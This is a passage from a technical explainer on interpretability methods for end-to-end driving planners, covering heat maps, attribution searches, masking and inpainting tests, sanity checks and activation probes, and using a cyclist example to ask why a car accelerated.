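The heat map uses only PilotNet's five convolutional layers, not the three later layers that turned their features into the command. The method averages all the feature maps in each layer. It then enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the layer before it, multiplies the two averages, and repeats this with each earlier layer until it reaches the image. A region ends up bright only if every layer responded there. The maps marked lane lines, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without lane lines, the parked cars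 along the side. They left out a crosswalk line that ran across the road. In one test drive, the map marked a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, PilotNet's training data included no such vehicle.

These regions look sensible, but the map could still be wrong, so the researchers tested whether the steering depended on them. They widened the marked regions by 30 pixels. Then, over 200 images, they compared the effects of shifting only those regions sideways, only the background, and the whole image. Shifting the marked regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

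The test works well for steering because moving the lane to the left should turn the car to the left. It is harder to say how a car's speed should change when a cyclist moves a few pixels sideways. Making the cyclist larger or smaller, as if closer or further away, would probably be a better test for speed.

A bigger problem is that the 2017 method calculates its map without using the network's output. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later PilotNet that outputs a trajectory. For such a network, the 2017 method would produce one map for the whole trajectory, so it couldn't separate the reasons for the speed from the reasons for the path.

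Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built attention into a steering network and then checked the resulting attention maps by masking. The network divided an 80-by-160-pixel image into a 10-by-20 grid and gave each cell an attention weight. Across three datasets with about 16 hours of driving, adding attention caused little or no loss of accuracy. On the Comma.ai dataset, for example, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, and 2.54 degrees for a PilotNet-type network without it.

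To check a map, they sampled 500 points from it, with more points where attention was higher, and grouped nearby points into what they call blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the blob from the map. They discarded 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai data and 58% on a second dataset.

Kim and Canny argue that the network has to attend to a place before it can dismiss it. For instance, it attends to bushes where road signs often stand, in case one is a sign. So a high attention weight on the cyclist would show that the cyclist's features reached the later layers, but those layers may not have used them. A very low weight is better evidence, since in a network like this one it means that hardly anything from that place reached the later layers.

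The 62% may be too high. If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, blacking out one at a time changes little, so the test discards both. The same problem arises with the two pedestrians who block a car's path. Kim and Canny also measured error against what the human driver did, so a blob that changed the steering without making it less accurate would count as having no effect. To explain an acceleration, it would be better to record the signed change in *v*, whether or not the new plan is worse.

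### What is in the marked region?

A heat map might mark a cyclist's red jacket. The map would look the same whether the network responded to a cyclist, an obstacle of that size, or a patch of red that resembles a brake light. In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this as knowing "where" without knowing "what", and they try to identify the "what" as well.

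The researchers trained an image generator called BlobGAN on 100,000 unlabelled driving images. It learned to represent a street as a set of ellipses, each with a position, size, angle and some numbers for its appearance, and to reconstruct the image from them. The researchers gave the 40 types of ellipse names such as "traffic light" or "front car" by comparing the pixels each one controls with labelled images, and added directions by hand. Gradients can be traced from the driving decision back through the image to the ellipses, so each named object gets an attribution.

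The attributions come from a variant of integrated gradients. The standard version fades the whole image in from the baseline at once, which breaks up objects along the way and can attribute influence to regions that had none. Shi and colleagues instead bring pixels in a few at a time. At each step, they score the pixels that haven't reached their real values, based on the gradient and how strongly each pixel belongs to an object, and move the lowest-scoring tenth towards those values.

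They applied this to a network that decides whether the car can go forward, brake, turn left or turn right. In one scene, the attributions traced a decision to go forward to a green reflection on a building. The researchers then drew red circles into the validation images, and 27.6% of the network's decisions on the altered images were wrong. The network braked in front of some of the circles. An ordinary heat map marked the circles, and BlobGAN represented them with the ellipse it uses for traffic lights, so the researchers concluded that the driving network had mistaken them for traffic lights.

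The circle experiment is stronger evidence than the label. It shows that adding a red circle can change the decision, although the 27.6% would be more informative if compared with the error rate for the same images without circles. The label comes from BlobGAN, a separate network that may divide scenes differently from the driving network. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, look for meaningful features inside the driving network.

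The four decisions are also too coarse to answer the question about the cyclist, because "forward" covers both accelerating and holding speed. In principle, *v* could replace the decision, which would give the cyclist's ellipse a signed contribution in metres per second.

### Six cameras and a whole trajectory

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang and colleagues, May 2026) deals with planners much closer to current ones. These planners take images from six cameras around the car and output a trajectory. The method divides all six images into small patches of similar colour and looks for the patches that the trajectory depends on.

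It does this with the sufficiency and necessity scores. Write *ŷ* for the original trajectory, and the bars for the size of the difference between two trajectories, taken over all their points together. For a set of patches *S*,

sufficiency(*S*) = −‖*ŷ*(only *S* visible) − *ŷ*‖

necessity(*S*) = ‖*ŷ*(*S* hidden) − *ŷ*‖

*F*(*S*) = λ₁ × sufficiency(*S*) + λ₂ × necessity(*S*)

The two λs determine how much each score counts. Yang and colleagues combine the scores because either can mislead alone. A set that is sufficient but not necessary may just be redundant background. When a set is necessary but not sufficient, hiding it may have disturbed the planner in some general way.

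There are too many sets of patches to try them all. A standard shortcut is to add patches one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises *F* most, but every trial means running the planner again. Yang and colleagues therefore search in two stages. They first merge neighbouring patches into groups and rank the groups. Then they rank the patches inside each group, counting the higher-ranked groups as already selected. A patch's attribution is the amount it raises *F* when it joins the set.

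The scores measure how much the trajectory changes but not in which direction. In the invented example, the planned trajectory puts the car 4.2, 8.6, 13.3 and 18.2 metres ahead after successive half-seconds. If hiding the cyclist changes these distances to 4.3, 8.9, 13.9 and 19.2, the planned speed at two seconds rises from 9.8 to 10.6 metres per second, so the cyclist had been slowing the car. If hiding the cyclist changes them to 4.1, 8.3, 12.7 and 17.2, the speed falls to 9.0, so the cyclist had been speeding it up. The necessity score is 1.2 in both cases, and it would also be 1.2 if the cyclist had only made the car move sideways by the same distances.

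An investigator could keep the two-stage search and replace the trajectory difference with the change in *v*. They would need to run the search twice, once for the patches that raise the speed and once for those that lower it.

Yang and colleagues had a different use in mind. They wanted to know whether the shape of a heat map can warn of a bad plan, on the theory that a planner is fragile when it relies on very little of what the cameras show. They ignore the signs of the attributions, scale them to add up to 1, and calculate three statistics:

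- Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a pixel's share of the total. It is low when a few pixels across the six images hold most of the attribution.
- Spatial variance, the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image. It is low when the attribution sits in one spot.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras. It is 0 when all six cameras have equal shares and 0.83 when one camera has everything.

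They tested three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on 150 recorded scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. A plan counted as a collision if its path overlapped an obstacle at any point, and trajectory error was the average distance between the planned path and the one the car actually took. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

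| Planner | AUROC for collisions, three statistics | AUROC, same statistics from random masking | AUROC, layout of objects only | Rank correlation of the three statistics with trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.768 | 0.642 | 0.611 | 0.310 |
| UniAD | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.552 | 0.299 |
| GenAD | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.635 | 0.307 |

The average AUROC is 0.77, or 0.67 when the maps come from a random-masking method called RISE. The number and arrangement of objects in the scene predict collisions less well, so the statistics measure more than how busy the street is. On scenes not used for fitting, AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.78, and the 10% of plans with the highest risk scores included 40 to 42% of the plans in the worst tenth for trajectory error.

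However, a rank correlation of 0.30 is fairly weak, and for UniAD the car's current speed alone had a higher correlation, 0.399. If the planner receives that speed as a separate input, a heat map of the camera images can't show the speed's influence.

All of this comes from open-loop tests, which use recorded data, so the plan never affects what happens next. A real car would plan again a moment later, and the cyclist might react to the car. Yang and colleagues warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as a safety certificate. For the car that accelerated, a highly concentrated map would be a reason to examine the plan more closely, but it wouldn't show what had raised the speed.

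### Deletion and insertion tests

Two heat maps of the same scene can differ, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Deletion and insertion tests instead check a map against the planner's behaviour. They measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model used.

In a deletion test, the investigator hides the regions in order from highest attribution to lowest, and after each step measures how similar the plan is to the original. If the map is right, the similarity drops quickly. Suppose a scene has four regions and the similarity goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The area under that curve is 0.38. A map that puts the regions in a worse order might give 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, with an area of 0.69, so a lower area is better. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order, so a higher area is better. Shi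 and colleagues also remove the least relevant features first, in which case the decision should stay the same for as long as possible.

Yang and colleagues compared their search with RISE and with EAGLE, a slower search that ranks patches without grouping them first. These are the results for UniAD.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
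| EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| Two-stage search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |

The two-stage search also beat RISE on the other two planners and was faster on all three. It took about 3 to 21 minutes for a single moment of driving, which is too slow for a warning inside the car, though acceptable for an accident investigation.

The comparison somewhat favours the search methods, because they choose patches by showing and hiding them, and the tests then show and hide the same patches in the same way. RISE doesn't select its patches to do well on such a measure. The results establish that the maps predict how the planner responds to hidden patches, but they can't show whether it would respond the same way to a road that really had no cyclist on it.

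Signed maps need a slightly different test. If the investigator hides regions in order of attribution size and ignores the sign, the effects of regions that raised the speed and regions that lowered it can cancel out, and the curve looks flat. It is better to hide the regions with positive attribution first and check that *v* falls, then restore the image, hide the regions with negative attribution and check that *v* rises.

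### Maps that survive a scrambled network

The best-known objection to heat maps comes from Adebayo and colleagues. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made a new heat map after each step. This process destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change a lot.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. The maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Guided backpropagation could therefore give an investigator a crisp outline of the cyclist even if the planner had learned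 nothing about cyclists.

In an integrated gradients map of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. This is because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's shapes show through even when the gradient is noise. But the signs became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to about zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation close to zero once the last layer is random. The usual practice of plotting absolute values therefore hides the sign, which is the part of the map that depends on what the network learned and the part that matters most for planned speed.

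Later work has weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Street scenes are arguably more like those images than like a photo of a single bird.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the scrambling test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top layers are scrambled, because the lower layers remain intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the top layers do. In their experiments, guided backpropagation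 did badly on the scrambling test but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients on a test that hides parts of the image.

The calculation of PilotNet's heat map leaves out the three layers that produce the steering command, so scrambling those layers wouldn't change the map. Yet the shift test showed that the marked regions did control the steering. This is probably because PilotNet only had to steer, so its convolutional layers learned to respond to things that matter for steering. That reasoning doesn't apply to a planner that has to choose both a path and a speed, because its lower layers will respond to the cyclist if the cyclist matters for either.

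Binder and colleagues still accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the network has learned, and researchers continue to use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that find objects in images, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier. For a driving model, it seems reasonable to scramble the layers that produce the trajectory and reject any map of *v* whose signed values barely change when this is done. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because noise also passes.

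### Holes in the image

Masking methods have a different problem, which is that the planner was probably never trained on images like the masked ones. Kim and Canny blacked out their blobs, and Yang and colleagues replace hidden patches with a fixed baseline value. Blacking out a cyclist leaves a cyclist-shaped hole instead of empty road. If *v* drops when the hole appears, the cyclist may have been raising the planned speed, or the planner may be treating the hole as an obstacle. The sufficiency score is more vulnerable to this problem than the necessity score, because it keeps only a few patches and hides nearly everything else in all six images. Deletion and insertion tests are vulnerable too, since deletion ends with an almost blank image and insertion begins with one.

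Binder and colleagues make the edit less strange by replacing the hidden region with a blurred copy of itself, which keeps the colours and removes the detail. But a blurred cyclist may still be recognisable as something on the road, in which case the measured effect of hiding it is too small.

Another solution is to measure the effect of the hole itself by hiding a patch of empty road of the same size, at about the same distance from the car, and seeing how *v* changes. If hiding the cyclist lowers the planned speed by 0.8 metres per second and hiding the empty patch lowers it by 0.7, most of the effect probably comes from the hole. Repeating the test with black, grey and blurred patches also helps, because an effect that changes sign with the colour of the patch can't be due to the cyclist. A more demanding solution is to fill the gap with a realistic picture of the road behind the cyclist,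 so the planner gets an image a camera could have taken.

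## Removing the cyclist from the image and planning again

Image-editing software can now replace a cyclist with realistic empty road, so the planner no longer receives an image with a blacked-out area. An investigator outlines the cyclist in the camera image, fills the outline with plausible background, runs the model again, and compares the new trajectory with the original. Like deleting the cyclist from an object list, this tests how the plan changes when the cyclist is removed, but it also works on an end-to-end model that has no such list.

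### Finding what made a driver stop

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) used an early version of the test to explain the behaviour of human drivers. They trained a network to predict from about a second of video whether the driver would go or stop, where "stop" included yielding and swerving. For each scene in which the driver stopped, they removed one tracked road user at a time from every frame, then picked the one whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

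Their network used partial convolutions, layers designed for repairing damaged images. These take a mask along with the image and leave the masked pixels out of the calculation, so they didn't have to paint in any background. To prepare the network for missing road users, they deleted random ones from the "go" scenes during training and kept the label, since a driver who went with those road users present would presumably also have gone without them. They couldn't do this with the "stop" scenes, where deleting a road user may or may not change what the driver does. For example, a car waiting behind another at a red light would still have to wait if the car in front vanished.

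The test data came from 104 hours of driving recorded by the Honda Research Institute, with the cause of the stop marked in some frames. Each score below is the percentage of frames in which the chosen box matched the marked one, averaged over ten levels of strictness. The middle column shows results for an adaptation of Kim and Canny's attention maps with masking.

| Cause of the stop | Random choice | Attention and masking | Li and colleagues |
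|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Congestion | 5.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 |

An explanation can score low here and still be faithful, because the marked boxes show what people thought had stopped the driver, and the network may have predicted "stop" for another reason. In one error, the driver was about to turn right, but the network seems to have expected a different manoeuvre and so reacted to a different vehicle.

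The way a road user is removed can change the result even when the network and the scene stay the same. When several pedestrians crossed together, the method gave all of them high scores, although removing one would have left the others in the way. Li and colleagues suspected that the partial convolutions had also weakened the features of the people next to the removed pedestrian. They instead painted the pedestrians out of the image one by one, ran the same network without the masks, and got lower scores for each of them. *DROID* (2021) extends the work with a redesigned model of the driver's behaviour.

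### Changing an object instead of deleting it

Deleting a traffic light can show that it mattered, but not whether its colour did. In 2022, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, started from the opposite decision and searched for a small edit that would produce it. Their image generator rebuilds a street from a map of its regions, such as road, cars and traffic lights, and a set of numbers for the appearance of each kind of region. The search adjusts those numbers to minimise

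decision loss + λ × distance from the original numbers.

The decision loss is small when the driving network makes the target decision, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small edits. The generator matters because a search over raw pixels tends to flip the decision with changes that nobody can see.

The driving network in this case was a classifier that chose between moving forward and stopping. In one scene, turning the traffic light green switched its decision to "move forward" even though a stopped car blocked the way. Green or red gleams on buildings could also change the decision, much like the green reflection that Shi and colleagues later traced. The supplement to *STEEX* also reports slight changes in road texture, which may point to another accidental pattern. The method keeps the layout of the scene fixed, so it could change the colour of the cyclist's jacket but not move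 the cyclist away from the kerb.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction by using BlobGAN, the generator that represents a street as a set of ellipses. The search can move, resize, rotate, restyle, add or remove an ellipse, and the user can limit it to one object or to changes in position. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier didn't output "stop". Bringing that car closer and making its lights clearer changed the decision. Adding brake lights elsewhere in the traffic also changed it, which the researchers hadn't expected.

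They also tested whether such edits help people understand a model. They trained a "can turn right" classifier with a deliberate flaw, so that a car on the left could also affect its decision. Twenty people studied example decisions along with edited images that reversed them, and another twenty studied the decisions alone. On new images, the first group predicted the classifier's output correctly 70% of the time and the second 52.5%. When asked what they had understood about the model, 65% of the first group used the word "left", which counted as spotting the flaw, and nobody in the second group did. This is good evidence that the edited images are better than no explanation, but the study didn't compare them with heat maps or simple deletions.

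An investigator could explain a speed by replacing the target decision with a target such as "no faster than now in two seconds". But the generator redraws the whole image, so the redrawn scene must produce the original speed before the investigator edits it.

### Hiding objects from a model that answers in text

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) measures the influence of every object in a scene, but for models that answer questions about an image. PixelSHAP outlines the objects, hides various combinations of them, and measures how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. It then uses those similarities to calculate a Shapley value for each object.

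Hiding an object completely is difficult. If the mask follows the outline exactly, it leaves a silhouette, and a model may well recognise a cyclist from a cyclist-shaped patch. A rectangular mask hides the shape but may also cover part of a car next to the cyclist. Goldshmidt uses the rectangle and then restores any other objects inside it.

He tested this on images for which GPT-4o had written a question about one object. With GPT-4o as the model under test, PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 60.6% of cases with the combined mask, 57.6% with exact outlines and 53.2% with plain rectangles. Picking the most central object would have been right 37.5% of the time. Plain rectangles changed the model's answers most but identified the object least often, so a larger change in the answers doesn't mean the edit is better.

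A version for traffic scenes, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), uses 250 driving images and typically needs 100 to 300 model runs for a scene with 10 to 15 objects. It still scores text, though the wording of a model's description of the cyclist could change when the driving should not, or stay the same while a planner chose a quite different speed.

### Removing 3,062 objects one at a time

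*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied realistic removal to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action driving model from NVIDIA, and measured its trajectory. The model can also write a reason for its plan, but the researchers ignored that text in this test.

The researchers chose the front-camera frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. Each frame had between 6 and 32 objects. A detector, YOLOv8, put a box around each object. A segmentation model, SAM2, turned the box into an outline, and Google's Gemini painted background over the object. Removing one object at a time produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The researchers ran Alpamayo on the whole set three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Each time, it received one still image from the front camera, with the inputs from all the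 other cameras set to zero.

Alpamayo generates several possible trajectories for the same scene. Write *p̄*ₜ for the average position of these trajectories at time step *t*, and *T* for the last step. The two measures are the average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD):

AD = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p̄*ₜ(object removed) − *p̄*ₜ(original)‖

FD = ‖*p̄*_T(object removed) − *p̄*_T(original)‖

An object's rank depends on its AD compared with the other objects in the same scene. These are the results for the main classes.

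| Class | Objects | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 48 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 78 |

Some of the results make sense. Removing a red traffic light moved the trajectory by an average of 0.758 metres, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Other results are odd. In one scene a tennis racket ranked first, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

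The bicycle figures don't support much of a conclusion. If the ranking were random, about 2 of the 28 bicycles would rank first and about 6 would rank in the top three, and the actual numbers were 1 and 7. The detector also treats bicycles and people as separate classes, so removing a "bicycle" probably left any rider in the image. To remove a cyclist, an investigator would have to combine the outlines of the bicycle and the rider.

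Larger objects tended to have larger effects. The first-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second-ranked 13,932. Panda and colleagues conclude that physically larger objects influence the model more. They may be right, since a nearby bus usually matters. But Gemini also has to generate more of the image when it removes a larger object, and that could itself change the plan. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. One way to test this would be to have Gemini repaint a bus-sized area that contains no bus.

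### How much of the change is noise?

The rankings changed a lot between seeds, which is the most worrying result. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank by AD, and only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. By FD the figures were 6.4% and 39.5%. These figures are from the paper's tables, but its text gives 5.6% for the first one and mixes up the share of top-three objects that stayed in the top three with the share that kept their exact rank (14.6%). The text also has a placeholder where the bus's deviation should be.

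The rankings weren't random, though. In a scene with 15 objects, about the average, a random ranking would put an object in the same place in all three runs 0.4% of the time and keep a top-three object in the top three 4% of the time. Exact ranks are also a harsh test when many objects hardly matter. A quarter of the cars had an AD of 0.054 metres or less, and such objects can swap places over a few millimetres. Changes in the top three are harder to excuse. If the cyclist ranked second in one run, it would be unwise to tell an investigator on that basis alone that the cyclist was one of the main influences on the plan.

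Panda and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo rarely relies on a single object and responds to the scene as a whole. Much of the measured deviation could instead be sampling noise, because the average of a few random trajectories changes from run to run even if the image stays the same. If the trajectories at some moment are spread along the road with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and each run averages 8 of them, the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 metres. The two averages would then typically differ by 0.4 metres with nothing removed from the image, which is as large as the mean AD for bicycles.

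Those numbers are invented because the paper doesn't give the real ones. It calls its measures "seed-stable" but doesn't report how many trajectories each run averaged, or how much the average varied between seeds when nothing was removed. Using the same seed for the original and edited images may cancel some of the noise, but the changing ranks suggest a good deal remained.

In 70.5% of scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average. This looks like weak evidence that one object dominates a typical scene, because the largest of 15 values is nearly always far above their average. For random values from a bell curve, the gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, and it is usually larger for skewed values like these, which can't go below zero.

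Removing an object also brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of the 2,975 cases counted. The researchers read this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical road user. But if the edits had no real effect, noise would move the best trajectory closer about half the time. A few improvements are too large to dismiss so easily, such as the 2.49-metre reduction in error when one car was removed. These cases would be a good place to start looking for objects that mislead the model.

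An investigator can measure the noise by running the unedited image many times, pairing up the runs, and calculating AD for each pair. Removing the cyclist counts as having an effect only if the resulting AD clearly exceeds the range found in those pairs. It also helps to know how far the plan could move, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's response with its response to blanked cameras. A shift of 0.4 metres is large if blanking the cameras moves the plan only 0.5 metres, but small if it moves the plan 10 metres.

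### Did the cyclist speed the car up or slow it down?

Even without noise, AD and FD couldn't be used to tell whether the cyclist had sped the car up or slowed it down, because a distance has no sign. The necessity score for heat maps had the same weakness. In the example used for that score, a cyclist who sped the car up and one who slowed it down would both get an AD of 0.5 and an FD of 1.0.

A signed version compares speeds instead of positions:

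effect on speed = average *v*ₖ(with the cyclist) − average *v*ₖ(cyclist removed)

Here *v*ₖ is the planned speed two seconds ahead in the *k*-th trajectory the model generates. The same formula works for acceleration. Suppose three seeds give these invented results, in metres per second.

| Seed | With the cyclist | Cyclist removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.2 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.3 | +0.2 |
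| 3 | 10.1 | 9.4 | +0.7 |

The average is +0.5, so the cyclist seems to have made the car go faster, but three runs aren't enough to be sure. If the cyclist had no effect and positive and negative differences were equally likely, all three differences would still have the same sign a quarter of the time. With ten runs, that would happen about one time in 500.

The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that with the cyclist present, half the trajectories overtake at 11 metres per second and half slow to 6, while without the cyclist all of them continue at 8.5. Both averages are 8.5, so the measured effect is zero, even though the cyclist changed every trajectory. It therefore helps to report how many trajectories accelerate, hold speed or slow down before and after the removal. If the car drove one of these trajectories, the investigator also needs to know how the system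 selected it.

### What the edit leaves behind

Removing a cyclist from an image can leave their shadow on the road or their reflection in a wet surface. To limit such traces in edited scenes for three driving models, Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal tools on a scale of one to five. ObjectClear, which can extend its edit beyond the object's outline to include shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.67 for removing these traces, compared with 3.44 for RORem and 3.21 for DiffuEraser. The researchers then checked the finished images and discarded those with visible traces, such as the red glow of tail lights from a removed car.

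An edited image that people rate highly may still be unusual input for a network. The fill that replaces the cyclist is also a guess, because no camera recorded the road behind them. The editing tool might add a lane line or a slightly misplaced kerb, and the planner could react to that. Repeating the removal with different tools, or with several fills from one tool, would show how much the result depends on the guess.

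Editing video takes more work than editing a single image, but a still image doesn't show whether a cyclist is riding at 15 km/h or waiting at the kerb, which must matter a great deal when deciding whether to overtake. Panda and colleagues gave Alpamayo a still image with the other cameras blanked, so its responses may differ from those in normal use. Manalu and colleagues instead removed the object from every camera and every frame in which it appeared. For one later version of Alpamayo, 157 objects required 1,332 outlines, between eight and nine per object. For a car with 30 seconds of memory, the investigator might have to edit hundreds of frames and keep the road painted in the cyclist's place consistent between them to avoid flicker.

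Neither study changed the record of the car's own motion. If the car had already begun to pull out around the cyclist, that record still contains the manoeuvre, and a model that tends to continue the car's recent motion may continue overtaking even after the cyclist is removed from the image.

If the car has lidar, the investigator has to remove the cyclist from the laser data as well as the camera images. Otherwise, the planner would receive an empty road from the camera and an obstacle from the lidar. Removing the cyclist from the laser data means deleting the points that came from the cyclist and adding the ones the laser would have recorded from the road or wall behind. Radar data needs the same kind of edit. If the edited data from different sensors conflict, the conflict itself might cause a change in the plan.

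Redundant cues are a problem even when the editing is good. Panda and colleagues mention scenes where a person on a crosswalk and two red lights all give the car a reason to stop, so removing one of them may not change the car's plan. This seems to be common. Manalu and colleagues looked for test scenes in the DriveLM dataset and found that most samples had no single removable object that a model would name as the reason for its manoeuvre. If two cyclists are riding side by side, the investigator should remove both, then put each one back on its own.

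### Moving the cyclist

If removing the cyclist doesn't change the planned acceleration, the test can't show whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected it but treated the path ahead as clear. Moving or turning the cyclist in the image can often show which happened, as in the invented results below.

| Edit | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Cyclist removed | 0.8 |
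| Cyclist turned to face across the road | 0.3 |
| Cyclist moved 1 metre further from the kerb | −0.5 |

This network can detect the cyclist. It plans to speed up more gently when the cyclist seems about to cross, and to slow down when the cyclist is further out in the road. The original acceleration was most likely planned because the network predicted that the cyclist would stay near the kerb. If all four values had been 0.8, the explanation would probably be that the network did not detect the cyclist or gave something else more weight. The test isn't conclusive, because a cyclist may be easier to detect against plain road than against a hedge. The investigator could reduce this problem by starting with small shifts that keep most of the background the same.

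Moving the cyclist in small steps also answers the contrastive question of why the car accelerated when it could have held its speed. If the plan changes from accelerating to holding speed when the cyclist is moved 0.6 metres further into the road, the investigator can say that the car would have held its speed had the cyclist been that much further out. The change might come at a distance most people consider far too close for a safe overtake. A deletion test could miss this, because the car might accelerate just as much on an empty road.

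Moving or turning the cyclist in the image is harder than deleting the cyclist. The shadow has to move too, and the cyclist has to look larger if moved closer. If the network takes several frames, the earlier positions must lead naturally to the new one, or the cyclist will jump sideways by a metre in a tenth of a second. Turning the cyclist in only the last frame causes a similar conflict, because the cyclist then faces across the road after riding along it in the earlier frames.

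## Finding the cyclist in the network's internal state

Editing an image shows how the plan changes when the cyclist moves or disappears, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. The evidence for that is in the numbers the network calculates between the image and the trajectory.

To link the car's planned speed to the network's internal state, an investigator has to show that the network represents the cyclist, that this representation changes when the cyclist appears or disappears, and that directly altering it changes the planned speed.

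### Readable outputs and probes

Some end-to-end models make it easier to check for a representation because they output more than a trajectory. UniAD, one of the planners in Yang and colleagues' collision test, also outputs a track and a predicted path for each road user, along with occupancy maps, which are grids showing where the space around the car will be occupied over the next few seconds. A track that follows the cyclist is good evidence that the network registered them. A missing track suggests that it didn't, though the network may still hold some information about the cyclist that was too weak to produce one.

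However, the track and the trajectory are separate outputs of the same network, and the planner may not rely on what the track shows. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that such outputs give clues to how a model represents the scene but don't identify the internal features the planner uses.

Many models have no such outputs, so investigators use a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to read a fact from the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass on). They record the activations *h* for many scenes, label each scene by whether it contains a cyclist, and fit

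*p*(cyclist) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only *w* and *b* change during this training, and the driving network stays as it was. If the probe is then right about drives it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that goes with a cyclist being there.

The planner might not use that information. Suppose a planner's internal state has just two numbers: *d*, the free distance ahead in metres, and *c*, which is 1 if there is a cyclist and 0 if not. The planner sets its speed to 4 + 0.2*d* metres per second. A probe can read *c* perfectly, but *c* has no effect on the speed. Something similar can easily happen in a real network, especially one whose image layers come from a general-purpose vision model and so describe many things unrelated to driving.

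The probe may also be detecting something other than the cyclist. If most cyclists in the training data ride in cycle lanes, a probe that detects cycle lanes will score well. The investigator should test it on cyclists outside cycle lanes and on empty cycle lanes.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that vision-language-action models controlling robot arms often didn't use information that was readable from their activations. Probes could easily read the instruction, but its influence on the arm depended on the task. Deleting the instruction cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.8% to 12% in one group of tasks, but only from 99.2% to 96% in another. The instruction mattered less where the scene alone made the goal clear. Similarly, a cyclist could always be readable from a planner's activations but affect the car's speed only when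 there is room to overtake.

To test whether the planner uses what the probe reads, the investigator can remove it from the activations and run the rest of the network on the result:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

This deletes the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction, *w*. In the two-number example, it sets *c* to zero and the speed stays the same. Grant and colleagues include this check in their method. A change in speed would show that the planner depends on that direction. No change would be weaker evidence that the planner doesn't use the information, because the network may hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

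### Directions for speed and type of road user

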